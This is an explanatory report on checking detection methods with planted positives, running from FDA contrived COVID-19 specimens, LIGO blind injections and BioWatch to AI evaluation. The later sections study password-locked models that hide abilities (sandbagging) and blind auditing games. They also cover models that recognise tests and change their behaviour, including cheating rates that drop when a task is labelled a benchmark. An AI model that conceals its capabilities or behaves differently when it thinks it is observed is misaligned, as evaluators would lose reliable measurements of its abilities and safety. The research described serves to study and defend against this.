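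On 29 February 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, began letting certain laboratories use their own COVID-19 tests before it had reviewed them. They first had to validate the tests, and few had samples from known patients. The FDA's *Policy for Diagnostics Testing in Laboratories Certified to Perform High Complexity Testing* (2020) recommended using what it called contrived specimens, which laboratories could make by adding viral RNA or inactivated virus to leftover patient samples. The minimum was:

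- 30 spiked specimens and 30 specimens without the virus
- 20 of the spiked specimens at one to two times the test's detection limit, and the other ten spread across the range the test could measure
- correct results for 95% of those 20, and for all the other specimens, including the negative ones

The detection limit was the lowest concentration at which at least 19 of 20 repeats were positive. A laboratory that wanted to test several kinds of sample had to submit the result for the most difficult one, such as sputum (coughed-up mucus). To check whether the test would mistake other viruses and bacteria for the target, the laboratory only had to compare genetic sequences by computer, a much weaker check than the Charité group's testing of 297 specimens.

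Most of the spiked specimens contained very little virus, which made them demanding in that respect. Thirty samples from hospital patients might include few so close to the detection limit. But the concentrations depended on each test's own limit. If one test could detect 500 copies per millilitre and another needed at least 50,000, both could pass, because developers would check the second on samples with 100 times as much virus. The second test could then miss a patient with 10,000 copies per millilitre. Laboratories had to document the detection limit, so the FDA could see the difference, but the policy set no maximum for it.

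The sample was also small. Even with no errors on the 30 negative specimens, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 9.5%. A test that detected only 85% of weak positives would still detect at least 19 of 20 about 18% of the time.

The FDA also asked laboratories to have their first five positive and first five negative results from real patients confirmed with a test it had already authorised. This could catch a test that gave many false positives, but it was a poor way to find missed infections. If 10% of the people tested are infected and a test misses half of them, there is a 76% chance that its first five negative results are all correct.

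On 16 March, the FDA's *Policy for Diagnostic Tests for Coronavirus Disease-2019 during the Public Health Emergency* (2020) extended the arrangement to commercial manufacturers, with the same figures for spiked specimens. For antibody tests, it recommended blood from patients with confirmed infections and did not offer the option of spiked specimens.

On 11 May, the FDA changed its recommendation for PCR tests to at least 30 positive and 30 negative patient specimens, but said it might consider spiked specimens if a developer could not get patient ones (FDA, 2020). Timothy Stenzel, who directed the agency's office for diagnostic tests, said in Labmedica's *FDA Requires Real Patient Samples for Emergency Use Authorization* that the recommendation changed because positive patient samples were now available. By then the FDA had authorised 59 tests on the basis of spiked specimens.

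The new rule still left some dependence on spiked samples. Developers had to use an already authorised test to decide which patients were positive, and the FDA might have authorised that test based on results from spiked samples. If both tests missed patients with little virus, the new one would look more sensitive than it was, as with any error that a test shares with its reference standard.

### Why spiked samples flatter a test

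Spiked samples can be too clean. Mucus and proteins in real samples interfere with PCR, so a test that works in water may fail in sputum. Wee, Sivalingam and Yap (2020) measured this in *Rapid Direct Nucleic Acid Amplification Test without RNA Extraction for SARS-CoV-2* by adding the same synthetic RNA to different liquids. With a standard mix of chemicals, they could detect 120 copies in water, but they detected nothing in sputum or nasal fluid.

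That is an extreme case, because Wee and colleagues were trying to skip RNA purification, which normally removes much of the interfering material. A mix designed to resist interference solved the problem and detected as few as 12 copies in both fluids. They also used a faster version of this test to compare a laboratory machine with a portable one.

| Liquid containing the RNA | Laboratory machine | Portable machine |
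|---|---|---|
| Water | 600 copies | 600 copies |
| Sputum | 6 copies | 600 copies |
| Nasal fluid | 60 copies | 60 copies |

In water, the two machines seem equally sensitive, but in sputum their detection limits differ a hundredfold. The exact numbers are unreliable because the researchers diluted the RNA in tenfold steps and ran each dilution only twice. This may also explain why the laboratory machine did better in sputum than in water. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the complete failure of the standard mix.

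Even these more realistic samples were simpler than a patient's. The sputum and nasal fluid came from one healthy member of the research team. The RNA was a fragment 99 letters long, whereas the virus's genome has about 29,900. The RNA was also loose in the liquid, so the experiment could not show whether the test would break open a whole virus and release its RNA. Inactivated virus is a better substitute in this respect, and the FDA accepted either.

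A set of spiked samples also varies less than a group of patients. Its makers choose the strain, the amount of virus and the liquid. Patients come for testing at different stages of illness, their swabs vary in quality, and some carry a mutated virus. Similarly, the WHO's SARS criteria did badly at the Hong Kong screening clinic because they described people already in hospital. AI researchers who plant a hidden ability in a model also choose what form it takes, and a dangerous ability that arises in ordinary training may look different.

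The FDA's experience supports these concerns. Its *Emergency Use Authorization Assessment*, an independent review by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, reports that some types of spiked specimen "masked performance issues for some tests", but does not report how many tests had problems or how serious they were.

A few patient samples are also not enough to measure how a test's performance differs between spiked and real samples. Dharavath and colleagues found that their test could detect 15 copies of synthetic viral RNA mixed with human RNA. They then tried it on 26 patients, five of whom had COVID-19, and it classified all of them correctly. They reported a sensitivity of 100% but said the test needed checking on many more patients. With only five positive patients, all detected, the true sensitivity could be as low as 55%.

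### Checking every test on the same material

Developers made their spiked samples from different materials, including fragments of single genes, synthetic RNA and RNA from the whole virus. FDA's *SARS-CoV-2 Reference Panel Comparative Data* explains that this made it impossible to compare their tests precisely. A test that appeared to have a lower detection limit might only have been tried on easier samples.

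The FDA obtained live virus in February 2020 and used it to prepare a common set of samples, which it began sending to developers in late May. Each set had five tubes. One contained a known amount of heat-inactivated virus, which developers diluted in fluid from uninfected patients to find their test's detection limit. The FDA did not tell developers what the other four contained. It used them to confirm the detection limit and to check whether the test also reacted to the virus that causes MERS.

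The results made detection limits comparable, but they came from spiked samples. The set contained a single strain of the virus, without the mutations that researchers had since reported, and the FDA said it could not replace the usual validation. Developers also ran the samples themselves. By December 2020, 147 of 195 developers had results that the FDA had published or was reviewing. The other 48 had not said where to send the samples, had not returned data, or had sent data the agency could not interpret, according to the FDA assessment, but none had lost its authorisation for this.

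Spiked samples remain part of the FDA's plan for the next outbreak. In its draft *Validation of Certain In Vitro Diagnostic Devices for Emerging Pathogens* (2025), the agency again asks for at least 30 positive and 30 negative specimens, but accepts that early validation "could be limited to contrived sample evaluation". In its response to the Booz Allen Hamilton review, the FDA also suggested that the US government agree with other countries on how to share patient specimens as soon as a new threat emerges.

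## Planted signals and alarms for events not yet seen

Some detection systems have to run for years without a confirmed example of what they are meant to detect, whereas developers of COVID-19 tests had real patient samples within months. LIGO, a pair of US observatories, began searching for gravitational waves in 2002 and first found one in 2015. BioWatch, a US government programme, has sampled city air for biological agents since 2003, and it had never detected an attack when outside reviewers assessed it in 2011 and 2015. LIGO's scientists could measure how well their searches worked before they discovered anything, but according to the 2015 review, the people running BioWatch had not reliably established what their system could detect.

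### Adding signals that LIGO should find

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space that Einstein predicted in 1916. LIGO's observatories in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, each send laser light down two 4-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes the lengths of the two arms by different amounts, much less than the width of a proton, and noise constantly disturbs the arms.

The most promising sources of gravitational waves were pairs of black holes or neutron stars (the dense remains of collapsed stars) spiralling into each other. General relativity predicts the shape of the wave from the masses and spins of the two objects. Physicists could therefore calculate signals that nobody had observed, search the data for matching shapes, and add simulated signals to check that the search found them.

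Scientists add signals in two ways. In a software injection, they add the calculated wave to data the detector has already recorded. In a hardware injection, they push one of the detector's mirrors so that the arms change length as they would if a wave had passed. Brown's *Testing the LIGO Inspiral Analysis with Hardware Injections* describes hardware tests made just after LIGO's first observing run, in August and September 2002. Software injections are easy to make in large numbers, so scientists use them to measure sensitivity. Hardware injections disturb the detector, so scientists make only a few, mainly to confirm that the software ones are realistic. Pushing a mirror isn't quite the same as a gravitational wave, but Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016) say in *Validating gravitational-wave detections* that physicists understand the difference well and that it matters only at high frequencies.

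Scientists can work out the volume of space the search covers, *V*, by simulating mergers at many distances and counting how many the search recovers. If a search lasting time *T* finds nothing, the rate of mergers is below about 2.3 ÷ (*V* × *T*) with 90% confidence. This is the rule of three again, with 2.3 in place of 3 because the confidence level is 90% rather than 95%.

*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reports such limits for the 2009–2010 run. They were 100 to 1,000 times higher than the merger rates astronomers expected, so finding nothing was no surprise, and the scientists could calculate how far their detectors fell short. An AI developer whose model fails 299 attempts knows the number of attempts but has no equivalent of *V* to measure how well those attempts cover the ability in question.

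### Shifting the data to count false alarms

LIGO's scientists also needed to know how often noise alone would look like a signal. They could not record noise alone, because nothing shields a detector from gravitational waves, so they used the fact that LIGO has two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart. A real wave crosses from one to the other in at most ten milliseconds, so the search keeps only events that appear in both at almost the same time.

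If analysts shift one detector's data by much more than ten milliseconds and rerun the search, a wave's signals in the two detectors can no longer line up. Any matches are coincidences, and each new shift gives another set of them. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*, by Abbott and colleagues (2016), applied this method to 16 days of data. According to *The PyCBC search for gravitational waves from compact binary coalescence* (2015), the shifts were in steps of 0.1 seconds. Sixteen days contain about 14 million such steps, and each shift gives another 16 days of noise, for a total of roughly 600,000 years. Doubling the length of the data quadruples this total, because there are twice as many shifts and each gives twice as much noise.

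The method assumes that the noise in the two detectors is unrelated. A magnetic storm that disturbed both at once would produce matches that disappear when analysts shift the data, so the method would underestimate false alarms. The observatories therefore have seismometers, magnetometers, radio receivers and other instruments to record such disturbances. A real wave in one detector can also match shifted noise in the other, but this makes the estimated false-alarm rate too high, which is the safer error.

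### The secret signal of September 2010

These checks test the search software, but people still have to decide whether to believe a result. LIGO and Virgo, a European detector that shares its data, therefore let a few members secretly plant signals. Analysts knew there might be none, one or several.

*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes an early exercise in which one planted signal arrived while the ground was shaking near Livingston. A quality filter discarded that period, so the signal was missing from the main list of candidates, although it stood out in a list made before the last filter. The details of the exercise came out before analysts had checked the discarded periods, so nobody learned whether the analysts would have recovered the signal.

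On 16 September 2010, both LIGO detectors picked up a strong signal. It seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so the scientists called it the Big Dog. They asked astronomers to look for an accompanying flash of light and began checking whether noise could explain the signal.

Abadie and colleagues first used 100 time shifts, which were enough to show only that noise would produce such a signal less than once in 23 years. They then used every multiple of five seconds as a shift over four months of data, producing the equivalent of about 200,000 years of noise. It contained five coincidences at least as strong as the Big Dog, or one in 40,000 years. Correcting for the six categories of event they had searched, much as the Bonferroni correction does, raised the rate to one in 7,000 years. All five coincidences were between the Big Dog's own signal at Hanford and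 noise at Livingston, and they disappeared when the eight seconds around the signal were left out. But leaving out those seconds would have assumed that the Big Dog was not noise, so the analysts kept them in and reported the rate of one in 7,000 years.

Scientists wrote a paper announcing the first detection of gravitational waves, not knowing that the signal was fake. An independent committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. On 14 March 2011, Jay Marx of LIGO opened an envelope and told them that the signal had been planted, with 300 people in the room in Arcadia, California, and another 100 watching by video.

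The analysts had found the signal but misjudged what it was. It represented a neutron star merging with a black hole, but had looked like two black holes in a different part of the sky. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* attributes this to the team that planted the signal, which had used old software with an outdated wave model and a sign error in the signal sent to one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these mistakes, they recovered the right answers. A planted positive can be faulty, and a larger fault might have made a good search appear to fail.

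The exercise tested the team thoroughly but was a poor measure of sensitivity. Detecting one planted signal out of one shows, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of detection is above 5%. The real sensitivity figures came from the software injections. According to a talk by LIGO (2017), the purpose of the exercise was to counter confirmation bias. Scientists who hoped for a Nobel Prize had reason to doubt the signal because it might be planted, while those tempted to dismiss it as a fake had to consider that it might be real.

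Planted signals also need careful records. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) ran modern software on LIGO's old data and found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007. They estimated that noise would produce something as convincing less than once in a billion years. Neither LIGO's public lists nor its internal ones recorded a planted signal within four hours of it. But the channel that controlled one of the Livingston mirrors contained the same rising signal, so someone had planted it without recording it. The software had correctly detected a signal, but the low false-alarm rate could not rule out a planted one because it covered only noise.

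### The first real signal

After an upgrade, the LIGO detectors picked up another signal on 14 September 2015. The scientists first suspected another secret test. Keith Riles, a physicist at the University of Michigan, remembers a weekly call on which one colleague reported that the injection team had planted nothing, and another asked, very slowly, for confirmation.

| | Secret signal, 2010 | Real signal, 2015 |
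|---|---|---|
| Source | Neutron star and black hole | Two black holes, about 36 and 29 times the Sun's mass |
| Time in the detectors' sensitive range | Less than 4 seconds | About 0.2 seconds |
| Strength (the search's combined score) | 12.5 | 23.6 |
| First noticed | Within about a minute | Within three minutes |
| Noise used for comparison | About 200,000 years | About 608,000 years |
| False-alarm rate | 1 in 7,000 years | Less than 1 in 203,000 years |

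The real signal was stronger than the rehearsal and had a different source. Abadie and colleagues had searched only for pairs with a combined mass of up to 25 Suns. They had left heavier pairs to a separate search because noise more often resembled their signals. The 2015 pair weighed about 65 Suns. By then the main search covered pairs of up to 100 Suns, but the first program to detect the signal searched for short bursts of any shape that appeared in both detectors. With that program alone, the false-alarm rate was below one in 22,500 years.

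In the weeks after the detection, the scientists planted ten signals similar to the real one, this time openly, and the search recovered all ten with high significance. They also checked that the early and late parts of the real signal gave consistent values for the final black hole's mass and spin. *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) used three times as much data and lowered the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to about one in 1.7 million years. LIGO made no secret injections during that run and, according to Biwer and colleagues, had no plans to make any in the future.

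### BioWatch

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up BioWatch in 2003, after letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in 2001, killing five. Staff collect filters from air samplers, and laboratories use PCR to test them for genetic material from particular biological agents. If further PCR tests confirm a positive result, the laboratory declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result", and local officials decide whether there is a threat to public health.

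The National Academies, scientific bodies that advise the US government, reported dozens of these alarms in *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011), none associated with bioterrorism or human illness. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 149 from 2003 through 2014 in *Biosurveillance* (2015). Investigators linked none of them to an attack or a threat to public health.

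Officials at CDC and others call these alarms false positives, though that depends on whether the system is judged on detecting an agent or an attack. Some of the agents occur naturally in parts of the United States, so an alarm can correctly detect one when there has been no attack. Similarly, Fong and colleagues' software found a signal that was in the data but had not come from space.

With no attacks, all of BioWatch's alarms would be false even if the system were excellent. DHS changed its laboratory tests in 2011 and 2012 to reduce false alarms, and there were none between the last change and the end of 2014. GAO considered this consistent with an improvement in specificity but did not investigate whether the changes were responsible, and the yearly numbers had already varied considerably before them. Neither the 149 alarms nor the period without alarms that followed could show how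 likely BioWatch was to detect an attack.

GAO concluded that DHS lacked reliable information on that question. Officials said the system could detect attacks large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. DHS had commissioned tests of the equipment but had not specified how well it must perform to meet that goal, so nobody could say whether the results were good enough. DHS also cited computer simulations, but had not combined them with the test results to assess the system against its goal. Testers could not release dangerous agents in a city, so they had used harmless substitutes and sealed chambers, which GAO said limited how far the results applied. GAO recommended that DHS put off any upgrades until it had set performance requirements, measured the current system against them and fully described the uncertainties.

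DHS accepted the recommendations but disputed some of the findings behind them. It said it had already established the system's performance and understood the uncertainties. It also said that one of its measures, the fraction of the population the system covers, linked the test results to its goal. GAO replied that officials had declined to explain how a given value of this measure would show which attacks the system could detect. A DHS spokesman told NPR (2015) that BioWatch "remains a critical part of our nation's defense against biological threats".

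GAO has since closed its main recommendation as not implemented, though it acknowledged that DHS took steps towards it and that such systems are hard to design. DHS met a second recommendation, to follow better testing practices when it considers new technology. In March 2024, it dropped a planned replacement for BioWatch after tests and other assessments showed that the key technologies were not mature enough. According to DHS's *BioWatch* (2026), a fact sheet from May, the existing system still operates daily in more than 30 metropolitan areas in 22 states and protects about a third of the US population. In April, DHS (2026) offered $10 million in new funding for the programme, to be shared among about 20 recipients.

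### Knowing what a true signal looks like

LIGO's main advantage was that general relativity predicted precisely what a true signal would look like. LIGO's second confirmed signal, in December 2015, was weaker than the first. The search based on general relativity found it, but the programs that looked for bursts of any shape missed it. When the scientists later planted ten similar signals, the theory-based search recovered nine with a false-alarm rate below one in ten years, and the burst programs recovered one.

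Even LIGO has this advantage only for some sources. Physicists cannot predict the waves from an exploding star nearly as well, so simulated explosions are a weaker guide to how well a search would find a real one. In 2011, the LIGO Scientific Collaboration warned that the first real signal might look nothing like the one it had practiced on.

No theory of comparable precision predicts how someone would carry out a biological attack, so tests with harmless substitutes leave more room for doubt than LIGO's injections did. But this explains only part of GAO's criticism, because DHS could have specified which sizes and types of attack BioWatch had to detect, and how reliably, without waiting for an attack.

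AI developers also lack a theory that predicts how a dangerous model would answer test questions. Before running a test, they could still define the capability they want to detect and how often the test must detect it, as GAO asked DHS to do. Google DeepMind's complaint that capability thresholds are too abstract suggests that developers have not yet fully done this.

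## Models with a deliberately hidden ability

AI researchers can create a positive example by training a model to hide an ability, then check whether testers find it, much as a lab checks a test with a spiked sample. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simple version, the password-locked model, which performs a task well when the prompt contains a particular password and badly otherwise. The researchers can use the password to show that the ability is there. They then try to bring it out without the password, as a tester would have to.

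### How the lock works

The researchers define a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, asking a model to answer as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. An ability is hidden from testers if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but they don't know that prompt. With an ordinary model, someone may always find a better prompt later, but with a locked model the researchers already know one that works.

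For most tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues took strong answers from a model with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), after extra training on the task, and weak answers from a much smaller model. They locked the larger model by training it to give strong answers when the password was present and to imitate the weak ones when it was absent. They did this for five kinds of task, none of them dangerous: writing code, solving maths problems, answering multiple-choice questions, explaining the mistake in a faulty piece of code, and a toy exercise in applying simple functions one after another.

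The score with the password shows how much performance there is to recover. Suppose a locked model gets 10% of problems right without the password and 60% with it. If testers who don't have the password can raise its score to 50%, they have recovered 80% of the hidden performance. With an ordinary model, they would not know whether it could score higher than 50%.

### What further training recovered

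Greenblatt and colleagues mainly tested fine-tuning, a little further training of a finished model on a particular task. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. They suggest this is because a whole written answer carries more information than a single letter and is harder for the model to memorise.

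Explaining faulty code was an exception. Even after fine-tuning on good demonstrations, the model scored well below what it scored with the password, probably because the explanations it gave with the password were better than the reference explanations used as demonstrations. Fine-tuning on the strong model's own answers instead recovered nearly all of the ability. Testers of an ordinary model can't do this, because they don't yet know how to get its best answers.

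The researchers also fine-tuned the locked models on poor demonstrations, using answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often got the problems wrong. The locked models then did better than Llama 7B but often scored far below their results with the password, and adding more demonstrations did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's for Claude 3, in which the company looked for weapons-related and hacking skills by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem would be worse for an ability beyond what any human could demonstrate.

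Testers who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to mark the answers. They can then have the model make many attempts and train it on the best ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining faulty code. It worked less well in maths, where the model's visible performance was so poor that it rarely produced a good solution to learn from. In one version, the researchers ran 50 rounds of 640 answers each, 32,000 in total. If a model answered correctly only once in a million attempts, there would be a 97% chance that all 32,000 answers were wrong, and the training would have nothing to reward.

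Demonstrations from one area often unlocked abilities in others. Training on one branch of maths restored performance across the subject, and training on either maths or code helped with both, even when the researchers had used a different password for each. However, demonstrations from a kind of task not used in the locking were not very effective.

### A blind trial at the UK AI Security Institute

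Those experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, and the people trying to elicit the hidden abilities knew that each model had one. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (sandbagging is their term for a model concealing what it can do). One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two with a hidden ability and three without, and another team had to work out which was which. To count as hiding an ability, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one task.

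The testers had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also fine-tune the models. At each stage they estimated the probability that each model was hiding something.

| Model | Hidden ability | Probability before fine-tuning | Probability after fine-tuning |
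|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | None | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | None | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | None | 95% | 95% |

After the first stage, the testers said that only Cedar should be deployed. Fine-tuning on a single demonstration changed their minds about Cedar, but it also made them less suspicious of Oak. At both stages they caught one of the two models with a hidden ability. They wrongly flagged all three of the other models at first, and two of them at the end. One success out of two is compatible with a sensitivity from about 1% to 99%, and Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate detection rates.

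The testers ran out of time before they could fine-tune any model on the hacking exercises, the only tasks where Oak's ability was hidden. When the researchers did so afterwards, one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The method could therefore have revealed the ability if the testers had had time to use it, and deadlines could cause the same problem in real evaluations.

Oak's password raised its score on those exercises by only 13 points, so the demonstration either taught the model something new or drew out an ability that the password had not unlocked. Cedar also scored higher after fine-tuning than with its password. A model's score with its password is therefore an imperfect reference standard, because the model can do at least that well but may be able to do better.

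Models without a hidden ability sometimes improved as well. Baobab gained ten points on a set of hard science questions. This was a false alarm for a team looking for concealment, but a developer who wants to know what Baobab can do might reasonably treat the higher score as the better measurement. In noughts and crosses, however, most of the models won or drew almost every game after one demonstration because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the moves. This is close to the look-up table described earlier.

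Choosing the demonstration is harder for dangerous tasks. A demonstration on science questions raised Cedar's score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its score on them. Oak's result is less encouraging than the 2024 finding that demonstrations from one area unlock abilities in others, although it fits the weaker results for tasks that were not part of the locking. Testers in biology may have no safe way to demonstrate the task that worries them most. If they train a model on a harmless neighbouring task instead, they could miss an ability hidden as narrowly as Oak's.

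Earlier studies had recovered locked abilities by training models to stop refusing requests, but Taylor and colleagues could not replicate this. They reduced refusals almost to zero, yet scores on most tasks fell. They point out that the earlier studies often trained on material much closer to the tests. For now, they recommend that developers fine-tune models on the task under evaluation, but they warn that nobody has yet shown how well this will keep working.

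The preparing team trained some of the models without a hidden ability to have odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages, to see whether the testers would be suspicious. This training sometimes lowered scores by around ten points, and the researchers had no reliable way to tell whether a model had lost an ability or started to hide it. They therefore allowed a loss of no more than five points and left out some combinations of model and task. A known negative in AI may itself rest on an assumption about elicitation, unlike the hospital samples that COVID-19 test developers used.

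### Newer locks

Researchers were still using password-locked models as test material in late 2026. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (August 2026) uses 48 models with suppressed abilities, made by applying four kinds of lock to three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. One lock is a prompt telling the model to answer badly. The researchers trained each of the other three into each base model five times, with different random starting points, which gives 45 trained models and three prompted ones.

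The 48 models far outnumber the two in the blind trial, but they are not independent positives, because models that share a base and a lock are likely to respond to elicitation in similar ways. They also answer multiple-choice questions in elementary science, which is very different from guiding someone through laboratory work. The larger set does let the researchers check whether a method that opens one kind of lock also opens the others.

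One newer type of password lock changes a model's internal workings as well as its answers when the password is absent. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses such a lock alongside an ordinary one, on the assumption that the newer type is harder to undo. The study's elicitation method needs an example of the model answering honestly. To get one without the password, the researchers write the beginning of the model's answer for it, which recovers part of the hidden ability. They avoid using the password because a tester who knew it would not need elicitation.

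### What a planted ability can check

If a model shows an ability when given a password, but testers fail to elicit that ability without it, their elicitation has missed something. Tests on ordinary models can't show this as directly. Success is weaker evidence that the elicitation works, because the planted ability may have been easier to find than a natural one.

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why a natural ability might be harder to elicit than one hidden behind a password. They had trained their models to do the hidden task especially well, which may have made the ability easier to elicit. The weak behaviour imitated the strong one, so it included some good answers for reward-based training to reinforce. A natural ability might also depend on context in a more complicated way than a password-locked one does.

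They tested part of this worry with the toy exercise. Most of their locked models had learned the ability first and the lock later, and earlier research suggested that such late changes are shallow. They therefore trained some models of 18 million parameters with the lock from the start. These needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same extent, although the total was still small. The result is reassuring about this objection, but only for very small models doing a toy task.

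Planted abilities could also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained the behaviour directly into their models, so there was no written reasoning that could reveal it. A model that underperformed strategically, without being trained to, might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to the testers' efforts and resist them. Using planted abilities in place of natural ones could therefore bias a sensitivity estimate in either direction.

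A model's abilities can become hidden naturally, without the model planning to hide them. Taylor and colleagues mention that training meant to remove dangerous knowledge can merely suppress it, and that training against refusals can leave the model giving poor answers instead. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. They made their own examples because so few natural ones were known.

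Locking a model also doesn't test whether the evaluation measures the right thing. Suppose the company with the troubleshooting quiz locked a model so that it scored 75% with the password and 40% without it. If its testers got the model back to 75% without the password, the company would know that its elicitation could recover that ability. It would still need evidence from outside the quiz to know whether a model scoring 75% could coach a novice through real laboratory work, or whether 60% was a sensible threshold.

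Researchers also cannot lock an ability that no model has. An existing model can supply the strong answers for code or maths, but for a capability with no positive examples, researchers have to hide a substitute ability, such as answering difficult virology questions. The locked model would then be both a spiked sample and a proxy positive, and testers would have to argue that elicitation methods that work on the substitute would also work on the dangerous task.

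### Misses that nobody planned

Some evaluations have missed abilities that nobody was hiding. The clearest case is the set of buffer-overflow tests described earlier, on which GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 100%. Meta published the lower score in 2024, and Google Project Zero's Naptime project published the higher one later that year. Meta had therefore underestimated an OpenAI model on Meta's own test. Solving every exercise didn't make GPT-4 Turbo a dangerous hacker, but the 5% score was not enough to rule that out.

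A similar gap appeared in tests of AI research ability. In its 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic scored the model at 0.24 and the previous version of Sonnet at 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks created by METR. METR had already got 0.51 from the previous version on the same tasks. The difference between the two organisations' results for that version was ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two versions. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so elicitation may not explain the whole gap. Even so, Anthropic's figures alone would have given readers a poor idea of what the older model could do.

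A model's score can depend on how the developer counts attempts. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only evaluation of AI research ability, then later recalculated it as about 0.72 by giving the model credit for several attempts instead of one. Counting several attempts is more realistic when a user can easily tell which answer is best, but less so when each failure is expensive or the user can't recognise a success. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers or letting the model reason in writing before answering, though it believed the effect was small.

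Password-locked models would not have exposed most of these misses. Greenblatt and colleagues designed theirs to check whether testers can find an ability that the right prompt would bring out. They say such models may be a poor guide to what better tools would add, and GPT-4 Turbo's main gain came from better tools. A company could recover every ability it had locked and still test its model with the wrong software, too few attempts or too little time.

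The documented cases also can't show how often evaluations miss an ability. They came to light because someone repeated a test, got a much higher score and published it. If nobody repeats a test, a missed ability looks the same as a correct finding that the model lacks it. Outsiders often have little evidence for telling the two apart, since developers have tended to publish scores without enough detail about how they obtained them. In its guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI asks them to explain how they checked for problems that could invalidate a result, including refusals that hide what a model can do and shortcuts that earn credit without the relevant skill.

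### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and if that makes a capable model do worse, the test becomes less sensitive. OpenAI has studied the general problem. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (OpenAI, 3 November 2026), Hsu and Arnesen write that models often recognise evaluations, speculate about their purpose and occasionally change their behaviour as a result. They compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations during real use. All six made the right decision less often in the evaluations, so these tests made the models look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed the results substantially, and a correct purpose shifted them in the opposite direction from a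 wrong one. An earlier OpenAI research post says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which examine how a model chooses to behave. The company's overview of its methods, *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026), discusses both this issue and whether results carry over to real use.

The effect may vary between models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment that added a line to one exercise identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. In this case the test would have made Fable 5.2 look safer than it was. Anthropic's audits of the related Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test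 and let this affect a choice. But the company's report gives little detail on how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. All these studies concern how models choose to behave, and none measured whether recognising a test lowers a model's score on a dangerous capability evaluation.

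## Human trials: checking proxy tasks against real performance

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Until then, companies could argue that a model scoring below human experts probably lacked the skill. Luca Righetti points out in a post for METR that this argument no longer works because models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks. It was less clear whether the high scores meant that a novice with o3 could now do laboratory work that had been out of reach, or only that the model was good at written questions.

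Settling this requires a laboratory trial that compares novices with and without AI, rather than better elicitation. Righetti sketched such a trial in 2024, and the following summer he helped run one with Active Site, a research non-profit.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use large language models (LLMs) and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The LLM group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For the internet group, the researchers blocked all the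 AI tools they knew of, including the summaries in search results. Neither group could ask other people for help.

Participants attempted five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with low-risk materials. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. The main outcome, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Scientists assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks.

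| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
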